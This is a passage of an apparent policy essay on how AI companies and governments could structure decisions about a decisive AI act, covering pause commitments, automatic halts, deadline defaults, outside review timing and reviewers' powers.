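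Rules written in advance may not last, either. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It dropped the rule even though, as it acknowledged, this had not happened yet. A delegate's conditions would come under the same pressure, and at the worst time, since the eight weeks begin with news about a competitor. Conditions that neither the company nor the government could change alone would be harder to drop.

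The risks are smaller when leaders delegate the power to stop. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August. If its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the process that triggered it halts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Staff who disagree or can't be reached therefore can't delay the halt past that limit. The rule does little harm when the alert is false, since the company can restart the process.

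A fixed deadline for a decisive AI act needs a default too, meaning a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the plan lapses unless everyone approves it by day 40, a stall becomes a dated refusal that somebody has to justify. But this gives opponents a reason to use up the time, and supporters may respond by rushing the analysis. If the plan goes ahead unless someone objects by day 40, a small circle can win by telling the others late, which is much too dangerous for an act that nobody can undo. Shorter deadlines for parts of the work, such as an intelligence estimate by day 10 and a complete plan by day 20, would address the delay without deciding the outcome, but analysts may state a conclusion on day 10 that they would have doubted on day 15.

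Required outside review works mainly against groupthink and capture, because it brings in people who owe the leader nothing. But it also makes a stall more likely and adds people who could leak the plan. Under Anthropic's existing procedure, the company shares a Risk Report with reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. That could take 37 days, about two thirds of the eight weeks. The company requires such a review only in limited circumstances and does not have to wait for the result before it acts, although it hopes to move the review earlier. Criticism is of little use if it arrives after a decision that cannot be reversed.

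OpenAI is considering an order of events that would suit the example better, with the safety case coming first. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a certain kind of large training run, though it was still working out the rules. A company could likewise require a written case before any operation against a rival. If it chose cleared reviewers in advance and kept them ready to read the case, a week might be enough.

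The reviewers' powers matter as much as their speed. If their approval is necessary, one sceptic can block every plan the others would accept. If they can only send comments to the chief executive, the chief executive can ignore them. A reasonable middle course is to have them report directly to the board and the president before the system runs. They could not stop the operation, but the board would at least hear about it in time to object.
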